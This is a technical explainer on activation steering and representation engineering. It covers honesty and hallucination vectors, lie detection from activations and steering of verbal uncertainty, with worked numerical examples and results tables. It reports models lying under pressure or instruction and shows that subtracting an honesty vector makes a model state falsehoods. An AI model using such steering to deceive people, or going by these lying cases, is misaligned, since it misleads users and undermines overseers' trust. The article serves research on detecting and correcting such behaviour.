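# Activation steering with representation engineering, and its use to control how confident or cautious a language model sounds

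## Directions in activation space, steering, and epistemic style

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. An engineer finds a pattern in these numbers that goes with a trait, such as honesty or doubt, then adds or subtracts some of that pattern while the model produces its answer. The technique belongs to representation engineering, a family of methods that takes its name from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues. The field grew fast. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues drew on more than 130 papers and noted that over 100 had appeared within a year.

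Researchers use steering to change how sure a model sounds. In principle, they can make a chatbot hedge more or less by adjusting the strength of a direction for doubt. But sounding unsure, being likely to be wrong, and declining to commit to an answer are different properties, and a vector labelled "doubt" might change any of them.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers describe activations geometrically. Two activations can be close together, for example, or differ along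 some direction.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not overwrite the activation that reaches it. It reads the activation, computes something from it (and from the activations of earlier tokens), and adds the result:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer computes

The running total is called the residual stream. Wehner and colleagues liken it to the intermediate memory of a program. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Mechanically, steering relies only on the fact that a vector added to the stream at layer 15 is still in the sum at layer 16 and is part of every later layer's input.

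### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector is a sensible way to add doubt only if doubt corresponds to a direction in activation space. This assumption is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as such directions. The further an activation lies along a direction, the stronger the feature. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of that work takes the hypothesis for granted and uses it to justify linear tools such as steering vectors.

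There is good evidence for the linear representation hypothesis in particular cases. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. From the activations at the fourth layer, a linear classifier could tell "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. Classifiers trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75%, which on its own would have seemed to count against the hypothesis. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms that a human would not have tried first. In another case, researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text drifted towards the bridge.

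The architecture gives some reason to expect this. Transformers do much of their arithmetic by multiplying and adding vectors, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that these operations can handle features that lie along straight lines with little distortion. But the paper calls the strong claim, that all features are clean and universal linear directions, "almost certainly false" for transformers. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle. Others linearly encode the relation between a country and its capital but not the relation between a company and its chief executive, apparently because countries appear with their capitals in the training data far more often than companies appear with their chief executives.

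The weak claim, that *some* features are directions, is hard to refute because any failed case can be dismissed as a feature that isn't one. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and dataset for every such claim. By that standard, a doubt direction at layer 15 of one model, tested on trivia questions, is a finding about that combination only, and it may or may not carry over to medical advice or a later model.

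A feature is *decodable* if a linear formula can recover it from the activations. The model *uses* the feature if changing the activation along its direction changes the output in the corresponding way. Papers often conflate these two claims, but decoding doubt from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model's hedging depends on what the decoder found. Showing that requires an intervention, such as steering.

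*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reports that the number of features a model can hold may be exponential in its number of neurons, even if it both stores and reads them out linearly. This complicates steering, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a model stores more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and pushing along one also pushes slightly along others.

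### Finding a direction

The most popular recipe is difference in means. To get a direction for doubt, a researcher writes or collects cautious texts and confident texts, runs both through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. The direction is the average of one set minus the average of the other:

v = mean(cautious activations) − mean(confident activations)

The choice of texts matters as much as the formula. Wehner and colleagues recommend contrastive pairs, in which the same question appears twice with only the trait changed, because unrelated texts differ in many other ways and all those differences end up in v. Researchers at first subtracted the activations of a single pair, but later found that larger sets give better vectors.

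Two dimensions are enough to see what can go wrong. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, and that the first stands for doubt and the second for formality. Three cautious texts give (2,1), (4,1) and (3,4), which average to (3,2). Three confident texts give (1,2), (−1,0) and (0,1), which average to (0,1). The difference is

v = (3,2) − (0,1) = (3,1)

and this vector raises formality as well as doubt, by one unit for every three. A single text is to blame. The cautious example at (3,4) happens to be very formal. Without it the cautious average would be (3,1) and the difference (3,0), which is pure doubt. Nothing in the procedure flags the problem, because the subtraction has no way to tell the trait a researcher had in mind from a trait that came along with it. Experiments on real models have turned up contamination of the same kind.

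A linear probe uses the same activations to classify texts. It is a formula, w·h + b, with weights w trained to make the result positive for cautious activations and negative for confident ones. It changes nothing in the model. In the example, the probe that leaves the widest gap between the two groups has weights in the proportion (3, −1). It scores the cautious texts 5, 11 and 5 and the confident ones 1, −3 and −1, so a cut-off at 3 sorts all six correctly. But its weight on formality is negative, so steering with the probe's weights would make the text less formal, whereas difference in means makes it more formal. Neither vector is the doubt axis. Many papers do steer with probe weights. One criticism that Wehner and colleagues report is that a probe captures only a direction, not how far to move along it.

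### The steering rule

With v in hand, the most common rule is one line:

h ← h + αv

The engineer adds α times the vector to the activation h at the chosen place in the network, and the model continues its computation with the result. α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the model towards confidence.

A new activation at (1, 1) is somewhat nearer to the confident group than to the cautious one. With α = 0.5 it moves to (2.5, 1.5), which is within the range of the cautious examples and slightly more formal. With α = −0.5 it moves to (−0.5, 0.5), which is less doubtful and less formal. With α = 5 it moves to (16, 6), although no example had a doubt value above 4. In a real model, the later layers would then receive an activation unlike any they processed in training, and the model would probably produce repetitive or broken text, which might not be any more cautious.

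Some methods guard against this by renormalising, or shrinking the steered activation back to its original length. This keeps the activation at a typical size, but it is also an intervention in its own right. In the example, (16, 6) shrinks to about (1.3, 0.5), so doubt rises slightly while formality falls from 1 to 0.5, even though v points towards more formality.

The rule leaves several other things open:

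- **Layer.** Experiments mostly favour the middle of the network. Agarwal and colleagues, whose 2025 study covered six traits including truthfulness and hallucination, got the best results at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues point out an oddity here: the theory that predicts linear directions covers only the final layer, and nobody has explained why the middle works better.
- **Token position.** An engineer can add the vector at every token the model generates, or only at the last token of the prompt in the hope that the effect spreads. Steering every token can be more effective and also does more damage to the model's other abilities.
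- **Strength.** The value of α means little without the length of v. The vector (3,1) has length 3.16. A researcher who first scales it to length 1 needs an α about three times as large for the same push, so strengths from different papers are not comparable at face value.

The simple rule also gives every input the same push. It adds as much doubt to an already cautious answer as to an overconfident one. Wehner and colleagues cite work in which difference-in-means vectors badly hurt performance on examples that already had the trait.

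### Epistemic style, and why wording matters

Epistemic style is the way a text conveys certainty, doubt and the limits of what its author knows. It includes hedges ("I think", "possibly"), boosters ("certainly") and plain statements with neither. Style can change without changing the content. For example, "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" give the same answer when someone asks for the capital of Mauritania.

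How confident a model sounds affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent. The players saw only the opening words of each reply and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time. They treated plain openings such as "The answer is", which express no level of confidence, the same way, also relying on them nearly 90% of the time. When the opening was hedged, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

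The damage from false confidence also lasted. In another version of the game, new players saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback after every choice. Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, then used hedges correctly for the remaining 30. Players scored 76% in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. When Marvin instead hedged five *correct* answers early on, players did worse at first, scoring 66%, but then recovered to 98%. These were small groups of Americans answering one kind of question, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the results suggest that too much confidence does longer-lasting harm than too much caution.

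Training seems to have wrongly discouraged models from hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model, which learns from human ratings which answers people prefer and then scores a language model's output during training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The people whose ratings trained it had marked down hedged text. The language models in the study date from 2023.

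Newer models know far more, but many still answer when they would do better to decline. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the testing firm's exam of 3,000 unpublished factual questions, with open answers and no tools. The exam's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the correct answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate excludes questions the model gets right, so a model with a rate of 59% that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly gives 236 wrong answers and admits ignorance on the other 164.

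Models that know more do not necessarily hallucinate less. Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers of all models, but Google's Gemini 4 models, which got fewer right, had much lower hallucination rates, at 4% for Argon and 11% for the stronger Carbon. Those are October figures from Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese news report. Here the exam measures abstention, or declining to answer for lack of knowledge, so a model could abstain often and still sound brash when it did answer.

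### Measuring doubt

Verbal uncertainty is the degree of doubt a reader would infer from an answer's wording. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define its opposite, decisiveness, as the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on the response. In practice, another language model usually estimates this probability, and researchers check its scores against human ones. Readers can disagree considerably about how much confidence a phrase expresses, and a single score doesn't show this. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for a lower and an upper bound on the confidence behind each hedge. The average English interval ran from 39% to 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence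 into the weakest hedges than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest claims.

Stated confidence is the rating or percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is. In multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, it was the worst guide of the four they compared, even though it looks like the most precise signal available. Hedges were a better guide, and the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options were much better.

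Semantic uncertainty sets the wording aside. A researcher asks the same question many times and looks at how much the answers differ in meaning. The usual measure is semantic entropy: group the answers by meaning, let p be the share of answers in each group, and compute

H = −Σ p ln p

If ten answers all give 1961 as a birth year, H is 0. If eight say 1961 and two say 1962, H is 0.50, and an even split between the two years gives 0.69. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times also scores 0, so low entropy indicates consistency but doesn't establish truth. Yona and colleagues use a related score for individual answers, which is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the one being scored. In the eight-to-two case, "1961" scores 0.8 and "1962" scores 0.2, while the question has a single entropy of 0.50.

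They compared this consistency with decisiveness in models from 2024 and found that, under a standard prompt, every model answered decisively even when its repeated answers disagreed. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have not fixed this. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the wording of the working tracked internal confidence poorly. They also found that "internal confidence" depends on how it is measured. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, an estimate from hidden activations averaged 0.82, one from token probabilities 0.61 and one from resampling 0.70. The model got 11% of those questions right. The three estimates are for steps in the working, not the final answer, so they need not match that 11%, but they should agree more closely with one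 another.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. To compute calibration error, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on five answers and gets four right, and states 60% on five others and gets two right. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

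A model can bring this error to zero even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got six of ten right, so stating 60% every time would have made it perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would have been useless for deciding which answers to check. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this distinction. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The original ten answers score 0.71, and the constant 60% scores 0.5.

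Lowering the stated figures from 90% to 80% and from 60% to 40% reduces calibration error from 0.15 to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers has not changed. A steering vector that only lowered every stated figure could produce the same improvement without making it any easier for a user to identify the wrong answers.

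## The 2023 honesty direction and the methods built around it

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which gave the field its name, used honesty as its main example and distinguished it from truthfulness. A model is honest if it asserts what it believes, and truthful if it avoids asserting what is false. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but not truthful. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, so researchers treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one.

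### Reading honesty from activations

Zou and colleagues call their reading method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. For honesty it works like this:

1. Take a set of true statements. Place each one after the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and again after the same instruction with "a dishonest person".
2. Run both versions through a chat model and record the activations at each token of the statement. A statement of ten tokens gives ten pairs.
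3. Subtract the dishonest activation from the honest one in each pair, scale the differences to the same length, and reverse the sign of every second one.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most. This first component is the "reading vector".
5. Score new text by taking the dot product of its activations with the vector, which measures how far they lie along it.

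The method fails without the sign reversal, because PCA measures variation around the average and so discards whatever all the differences have in common. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for honesty and one for something irrelevant, and that four differences are (3,1), (3,−1), (3,−1) and (3,1). Their average is (3,0). After PCA subtracts that, only the irrelevant number varies, so PCA returns the wrong axis. With the second and fourth reversed, the differences are (3,1), (−3,1), (3,−1) and (−3,−1). These average to zero and spread three times as far along the honesty axis as along the other, so PCA returns the honesty axis. A few labelled examples then show which end of that axis is honest, because PCA doesn't determine this.

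Difference in means would have given (3,0) from the same data in one step. It also did best overall when Zou and colleagues compared ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a scenario is. A logistic regression probe classified scenarios most accurately, but steering with its weights barely changed the model's text.

The honesty vector told held-out honest and dishonest examples apart with over 90% accuracy, but this was a weak test because those examples contained the same two instructions. A better test used scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but neither instruction. Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model, admitted to copying homework in one scenario and told the police that a killing was self-defence in another. The vector's scores indicated clearly more dishonesty in the second. Zou and colleagues turned the vector into a lie detector by adding up its scores, with the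 sign reversed, over the middle 20 layers.

The detector also flagged the words "say that I did better" in an answer that advised against lying about a grade. Zou and colleagues count this as detecting thoughts about dishonesty. A simpler explanation is that the vector responds to the topic of lying, whoever is doing it. Their immorality vector had a similar problem and responded to "use the gun" in harmless text.

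"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" reads truthfulness separately from honesty, with a different prompt. The prompt asks the model to consider "the amount of truthfulness" in an answer, and the method takes the activation at the last token. The paper tests this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Under standard multiple-choice scoring, which counts the answer the model gives the highest probability as its choice, Llama 2 70B Chat got 29.9% right. Picking the answer with the highest truthfulness reading raised that to as much as 69.8%. For the 7B model, accuracy rose from 31.0% to as much as 58.9%.

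Zou and colleagues attribute much of this gap to dishonesty, meaning that the models knew the right answer but gave another. But the 70B model already scored 59.2% when asked to rate each answer's truthfulness in words on a seven-step scale, so most of its gap closes without looking inside the model. The most likely text to follow a question is often a popular myth, and a model that ranks the myth first may be predicting text rather than lying. The 7B model provides better evidence for the method because it scored only 32.2% when asked for ratings.

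The reading was also less accurate when the prompt included a user's randomly chosen opinion of how truthful an answer was. For the 7B model, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.9%. Reading the activation at a token inside the word "truthfulness" reduced the drop to 0.6 points (52.4% to 51.8%), but this fix did not work reliably in the 70B model.

### Three ways to control a model

The simplest way to control the model is to add the reading vector to its activations or subtract it. When asked for a fact about the world, a model said that Everest is the highest mountain. When the honesty vector was subtracted, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the vector made a model that had been lying about the mountain answer correctly. These examples are demonstrations, and the method changes the activations in the same way whatever the question.

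A *contrast vector* adapts to the input. While the model answers, the engineer runs the same text through it twice more, once with each of two opposite instructions, and adds a multiple of the difference between those two runs' activations to the ordinary run. Changing an early layer affects all the later ones, so the differences must be calculated one layer at a time. This takes more than three times the usual computation.

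The third method, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), moves that cost into training. For each training text x, it sets a target activation

t = h(x) + α[h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

where h(x) is the original model's activation and x⁺ and x⁻ are the same text with the two opposite instructions. Training then adjusts the model until its activation on plain x is close to t. "Low-rank" means that the adjustment uses few numbers. A weight matrix in Llama 2 7B's attention layers has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, and a rank-8 adapter changes it through two thin matrices with 65,536 entries between them. Engineers can merge the adapter into the model afterwards, so it costs nothing extra to run. It also can't be turned up or down like a steering vector.

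Zou and colleagues used TruthfulQA to test all three and a version of activation addition, an earlier method that uses a single pair of prompts. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model got right.

| Llama 2 Chat | No control | Activation addition | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 47.9 | 42.3 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 47.5 |

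The contrast vector gained 17 and 18 points. The fixed reading vector, the closest of the three to the steering vectors in most later work, gained 3 and 6.5. This experiment used the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", attached to ordinary requests, so it did not test the honest-person direction from the lie detector. Telling the models to be truthful did not raise their scores, so the comparison with the untruthful run must have contributed to the gains.

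TruthfulQA measures accuracy, which a model can improve without becoming more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tested honesty more directly. They asked models neutral questions to establish what they believed, then pressured them to say otherwise, for instance in a press statement. They counted a model as lying if it contradicted its earlier answer. LoRRA raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 6.6 points and that of the 13B model by 13.1. A system prompt asking for honesty raised them by 12.2 and 8.8, so neither method was clearly better. The score counts evasive answers as not lying, so a model could improve just by taking a position less often.

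### Three related methods from 2023

Other groups were developing similar methods at the same time, on models that are now several generations old. The methods differ in what they compare to get a vector and in where they add it.

**Activation addition** needs only one pair of prompts, which can be single words, and uses no averaging or PCA. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" at one layer, multiplied the result by a coefficient, and added it only at the start of the user's prompt. A vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

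Sentiment was harder to steer. The researchers gave OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the openings of negative film reviews to finish in a positive tone. Steering raised its success rate from 44.5% to 56.4%, but also raised the text's perplexity from 9.4 to 21.0. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model. Turner and colleagues report trying various pairs by hand until they found ones that worked, and they list some that failed.

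**Inference-time intervention** starts from labelled answers, with no instructions to be honest or otherwise. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each marked true or false, and ran them through LLaMA-7B. They worked on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and trained a linear probe on each one. The best probe told true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, while many did no better than chance. The method steers only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes:

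x ← x + ασθ

Here x is the head's output, θ is the truthful direction, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. Because the formula includes σ, setting α = 15 moves every head's output by 15 of that head's standard deviations.

The attention heads to steer were selected with probes, but the probes' weights made poor steering directions. Models were scored by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The unsteered model scored 30.5%, compared with 31.2% when steered in a random direction, 34.8% with probe weights, and 42.3% with the difference in means. Steering improved two chat versions of LLaMA more, raising Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%.

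The score includes informativeness because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer. Vicuna's truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while its informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, as calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthful rate. On multiple-choice questions, where it could not decline to answer, it improved only from 33.3% to 38.9%. LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often as steering strength increased. Some of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from declining to answer. But the directions also helped on other tests, with LLaMA-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice versions of real Google queries rising from 46.6% to 51.3%.

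**Contrastive activation addition** is as simple as activation addition but averages over hundreds of pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues took two-option questions, mostly from existing Anthropic test sets, and appended either "A" or "B". The two texts in a pair differ only in that letter, and the vector is the mean difference in activations at the letter. The method adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, unlike activation addition, and acts on the whole residual stream, unlike inference-time intervention.

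One of its seven vectors was for hallucination, built from 1,000 questions that GPT-4 generated. On 50 new questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the hallucinated option an average probability of 0.54. Adding the vector raised this to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.42. A system prompt with an instruction to be very accurate lowered the probability only to 0.47. The effect was smaller in free text from the 7B model, which GPT-4 rated for hallucination from 0 to 10. The score was 3.28 without steering, 3.84 with the vector added and 2.60 with it subtracted.

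When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector from the 13B model, the average probability it gave to correct answers on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Adding the vector gave 0.64. They regard these changes as minor, but subtracting a vector that separates fact from invention should not lower the score on a test of knowledge. The training questions may explain why it did. One is about what evidence supports the influence of Harry Potter's Marauder's Map on America's entry into the First World War, with one answer that plays along and another that rejects the premise. A vector built from such pairs may largely encode willingness to go along with a question, and subtracting it would make the model more sceptical without making it better informed.

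### Persona vectors

All these methods require a person to design the contrast. Chen and colleagues automated that step in 2025 with a procedure that builds a "persona vector" from a written description of a trait. Hallucination is again among the traits and seems to be a difficult one.

The best evidence for this comes from *Neural Transparency* (2025), in which another group tested persona vectors for eight traits. The researchers had the language model Haiku write system prompts that called for each trait at five levels of intensity, with five prompts per level. The intended level explained 73–90% of the variation in the vector's readings for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

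The researchers attribute the low figure to the trait's "behavioral complexity". A more specific reason may be that formality is visible in the words themselves, whereas a fabricated date looks just like a real one and is a hallucination only because it doesn't match the facts. The test covers only reading, so it doesn't show how much steering with the vector would change the number of false statements a model makes.

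### Honesty, compliance or truth?

Both versions in each pair used to build the honesty vector contain the same true statement, so its truth cancels out in the subtraction. The vector is therefore not a direction for true as opposed to false text. Inference-time intervention has the opposite design, varying the truth of the statements but not the instructions.

Two candidates remain, honesty and compliance with the instruction, and the pairs cannot separate them. A true statement fits the role after the "honest" instruction, because an honest person would say it, but not after the "dishonest" instruction. Honesty and compliance therefore change together in the first two rows below, the only combinations that Zou and colleagues used.

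| Instruction | Statement | Honest role | True statement | Fits the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | True | yes | yes | yes |
| Dishonest | True | no | yes | no |
| Honest | False | yes | no | no |
| Dishonest | False | no | no | yes |

Using all four rows would help. The difference in compliance is reversed for false statements, so averaging the honest-minus-dishonest difference over true and false statements would cancel the effect of compliance and leave the role. (The problem is smaller at the early tokens of a statement, where the text hasn't yet turned out true or false.) Even then, the vector would represent a role the model was told to play. Calling it honesty requires evidence that it also tracks lies the model wasn't told to tell. The police scenario and the gains on MASK both provide such evidence, although the first is a single example and the second may partly reflect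 evasion.

A later study suggests that the difference between honest and dishonest prompts comes mostly from the dishonest one. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had models judge statements as true or false under a truthful, a neutral or a deceptive instruction. Llama 3.1 8B judged about 97% of simple statements correctly under the truthful and neutral instructions, but only about 10% under the deceptive one. Its internal features were nearly the same for truthful and neutral instructions, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means the same direction). The deceptive instruction shifted them sharply, most strongly around layers 10 to 16.

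Long and colleagues also trained probes that could predict the model's answer under every instruction, and they infer that the model retains the facts while it deceives. The probes can't establish this, because under the deceptive instruction the requested answer is always the reverse of the truth. A probe that predicts one also predicts the other, so it could be detecting either the fact or the planned reply.

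The similarity between truthful and neutral prompts matters more for steering. If a model behaves by default much as it does when told to be honest, then an "honest minus dishonest" vector mainly measures distance from deliberate deception. Subtracting it should produce lies, as it did with Everest. Adding it should help when a model is instructed or pressured to deceive, but should do little to correct ordinary mistakes. Long and colleagues did not steer their models, so this remains a prediction, but it fits the small gains from the fixed reading vector on TruthfulQA.

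## Steering how much doubt a model puts into words

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to change how sure a model's answers sound, whereas the 2023 methods mostly tried to make answers truer. If a model doesn't know which city is England's 29th largest, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth?" is a better reply than "It's Bournemouth!" Ji and colleagues report that a single direction, which they call the verbal uncertainty feature, controls how uncertain the wording sounds in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

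### Scoring answers for doubt

Finding the direction required a doubt score for each of thousands of answers. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads each answer and scores its decisiveness from 0 to 1, based only on the wording. The doubt score, called verbal uncertainty, is one minus the decisiveness score. The judge's prompt contains four worked examples, all answers to a question about which television episode shows a character becoming a profiler.

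| Answer | Decisiveness | Verbal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" it was season 6, episode 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Not really sure, but it may be episode 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Either the first or the second episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't know which episode the question means | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This scale measures both hedging and abstention. A guess with three hedges scores 0.4, and anything above about 0.5 is likely to be an abstention.

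Four of the paper's authors rated 50 answers by hand, and their average ratings agreed well with the judge's (a rank correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.73 among the raters themselves). But they used nearly the same instructions and examples as the judge, so the agreement shows only that the judge applies the scale as its designers do. Ordinary readers might perceive a different amount of doubt.

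Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings for 115 expressions of uncertainty and found that models often attach much less doubt to words such as "possible" than people do. When they used the human ratings to predict which of GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems were right, the predictions were worse than chance. Their evidence comes from models' own answers, so it applies only indirectly to a model that judges someone else's answers.

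### From scores to a vector

Ji and colleagues prompted each model to answer questions and to hedge when unsure. They then selected the questions whose answers expressed the most and the least doubt. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the answer begins, computed the difference between the two groups' means, and scaled the resulting vector to length 1.

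The two groups contain different questions, so they do not form contrastive pairs. Questions that a model answers doubtfully tend to be about obscure people and places, so some of the vector may represent obscurity.

The cut-offs matter more because they largely exclude hedged answers, which the method is meant to produce, from both groups. For the correction experiments described below, the doubtful group consists of questions scoring at least 0.9, and the confident group of questions scoring at most 0.05. A question's score is the average over several sampled answers. If the model declined in some samples (1.0 each) and gave heavily hedged guesses in the rest (0.4 each), it would have to decline in at least five-sixths of them for the average to reach 0.9. The vector therefore mostly compares questions the model declines with questions it answers flatly.

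The direction carries over between datasets. Ji and colleagues extracted vectors from TriviaQA (questions written by trivia enthusiasts), NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and PopQA (questions generated from a database of facts). Within each model, the three vectors pointed in similar directions from the middle layers onwards. Adding the TriviaQA vector raised the judged doubt of answers to the other two sets, and subtracting the vector lowered it. In the correction experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the TriviaQA vector did exactly as well on NQ-Open as a vector built from all three datasets, and nearly as well on PopQA. This is good evidence that the direction is not specific to one dataset, although all three consist of short factual questions in English.

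Ji and colleagues add a steering vector to every token's activations at each of 17 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, and at 12 in Qwen. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so α = 1 is a much larger push than it would be at a single layer. Qwen's activation vectors are longer, so adding a vector of length 1 changes them proportionally less, and the same α has less effect.

### Setting the strength by the gap

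Adding the same doubt to every answer would also make the model hedge on things it knows. Ji and colleagues' correction method, mechanistic uncertainty calibration, therefore sets the strength separately for each question:

α = clip(H / ln N − VU, 0, α_max)

H is the semantic entropy of N sampled answers, and VU is their verbal uncertainty. Dividing H by its maximum, ln N (2.30 for ten samples), puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. "Clip" replaces negative results with 0 and results above the ceiling α_max with α_max.

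Suppose a model's answers to a question disagree widely (a scaled entropy of 0.8) but sound sure (a verbal uncertainty of 0.2). The gap is 0.6, so the method adds the vector at a strength of 0.6. If the scaled entropy is 0.3 and the verbal uncertainty is 0.5, the gap is −0.2 and the method does nothing. It can only add doubt, so it doesn't correct an answer that hedges too much.

The zero limit also prevents the method from pushing the model to sound more confident when it consistently declines to answer. When asked which television creatures ate blue string pudding, Llama declined ten times out of ten. All ten replies meant the same thing, so the entropy was 0 although the model plainly did not know the answer. The model consistently declined 31% of PopQA questions, which probably explains much of why the correlation between semantic and verbal uncertainty was only 0.05 there, compared with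 0.59 on TriviaQA.

Entropy is also an imperfect guide to error. When asked to divide a third by a half, the model answered 6 instead of two-thirds. Of ten further samples, six also reached 6 and four broke off before giving a result, but all ten were grouped as having the same meaning. The entropy was therefore 0, so the method would add no doubt to the wrong answer. Another question asked for the winner of the 2013 Grand National. The sampled answers that Ji and colleagues print all name the right horse, Auroras Encore, but disagree about the jockey and the winning time. Those invented details raised the entropy to 1.83, or 0.79 on the scaled version. After steering, the model replied that it had no real-time data and could not name the winner.

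The published formula also seems to be incomplete. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 and a ceiling above 1 should make no difference. Yet Ji and colleagues set the ceiling at 3 for Qwen and 4 for Llama 3.1 70B, and raising Qwen's from 1 to 5 changed the results considerably. Their code presumably multiplies the gap by something the formula leaves out.

The method steers only when a detector flags a likely hallucination. The detector is a logistic regression on semantic and verbal uncertainty. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding verbal uncertainty raised the detector's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA and from 0.712 to 0.757 on PopQA. Some of that gain may be trivial, because Ji and colleagues count a declined answer as not hallucinated, and high verbal uncertainty is a good sign that the model declined. Declining is also far more common on PopQA, where the gain was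 larger.

### Gains and costs

Ji and colleagues define a confident hallucination as a wrong answer whose verbal uncertainty is below a threshold. The table gives average percentages over the three datasets, before and after the correction.

| Model | Confident hallucinations | All hallucinations | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
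| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
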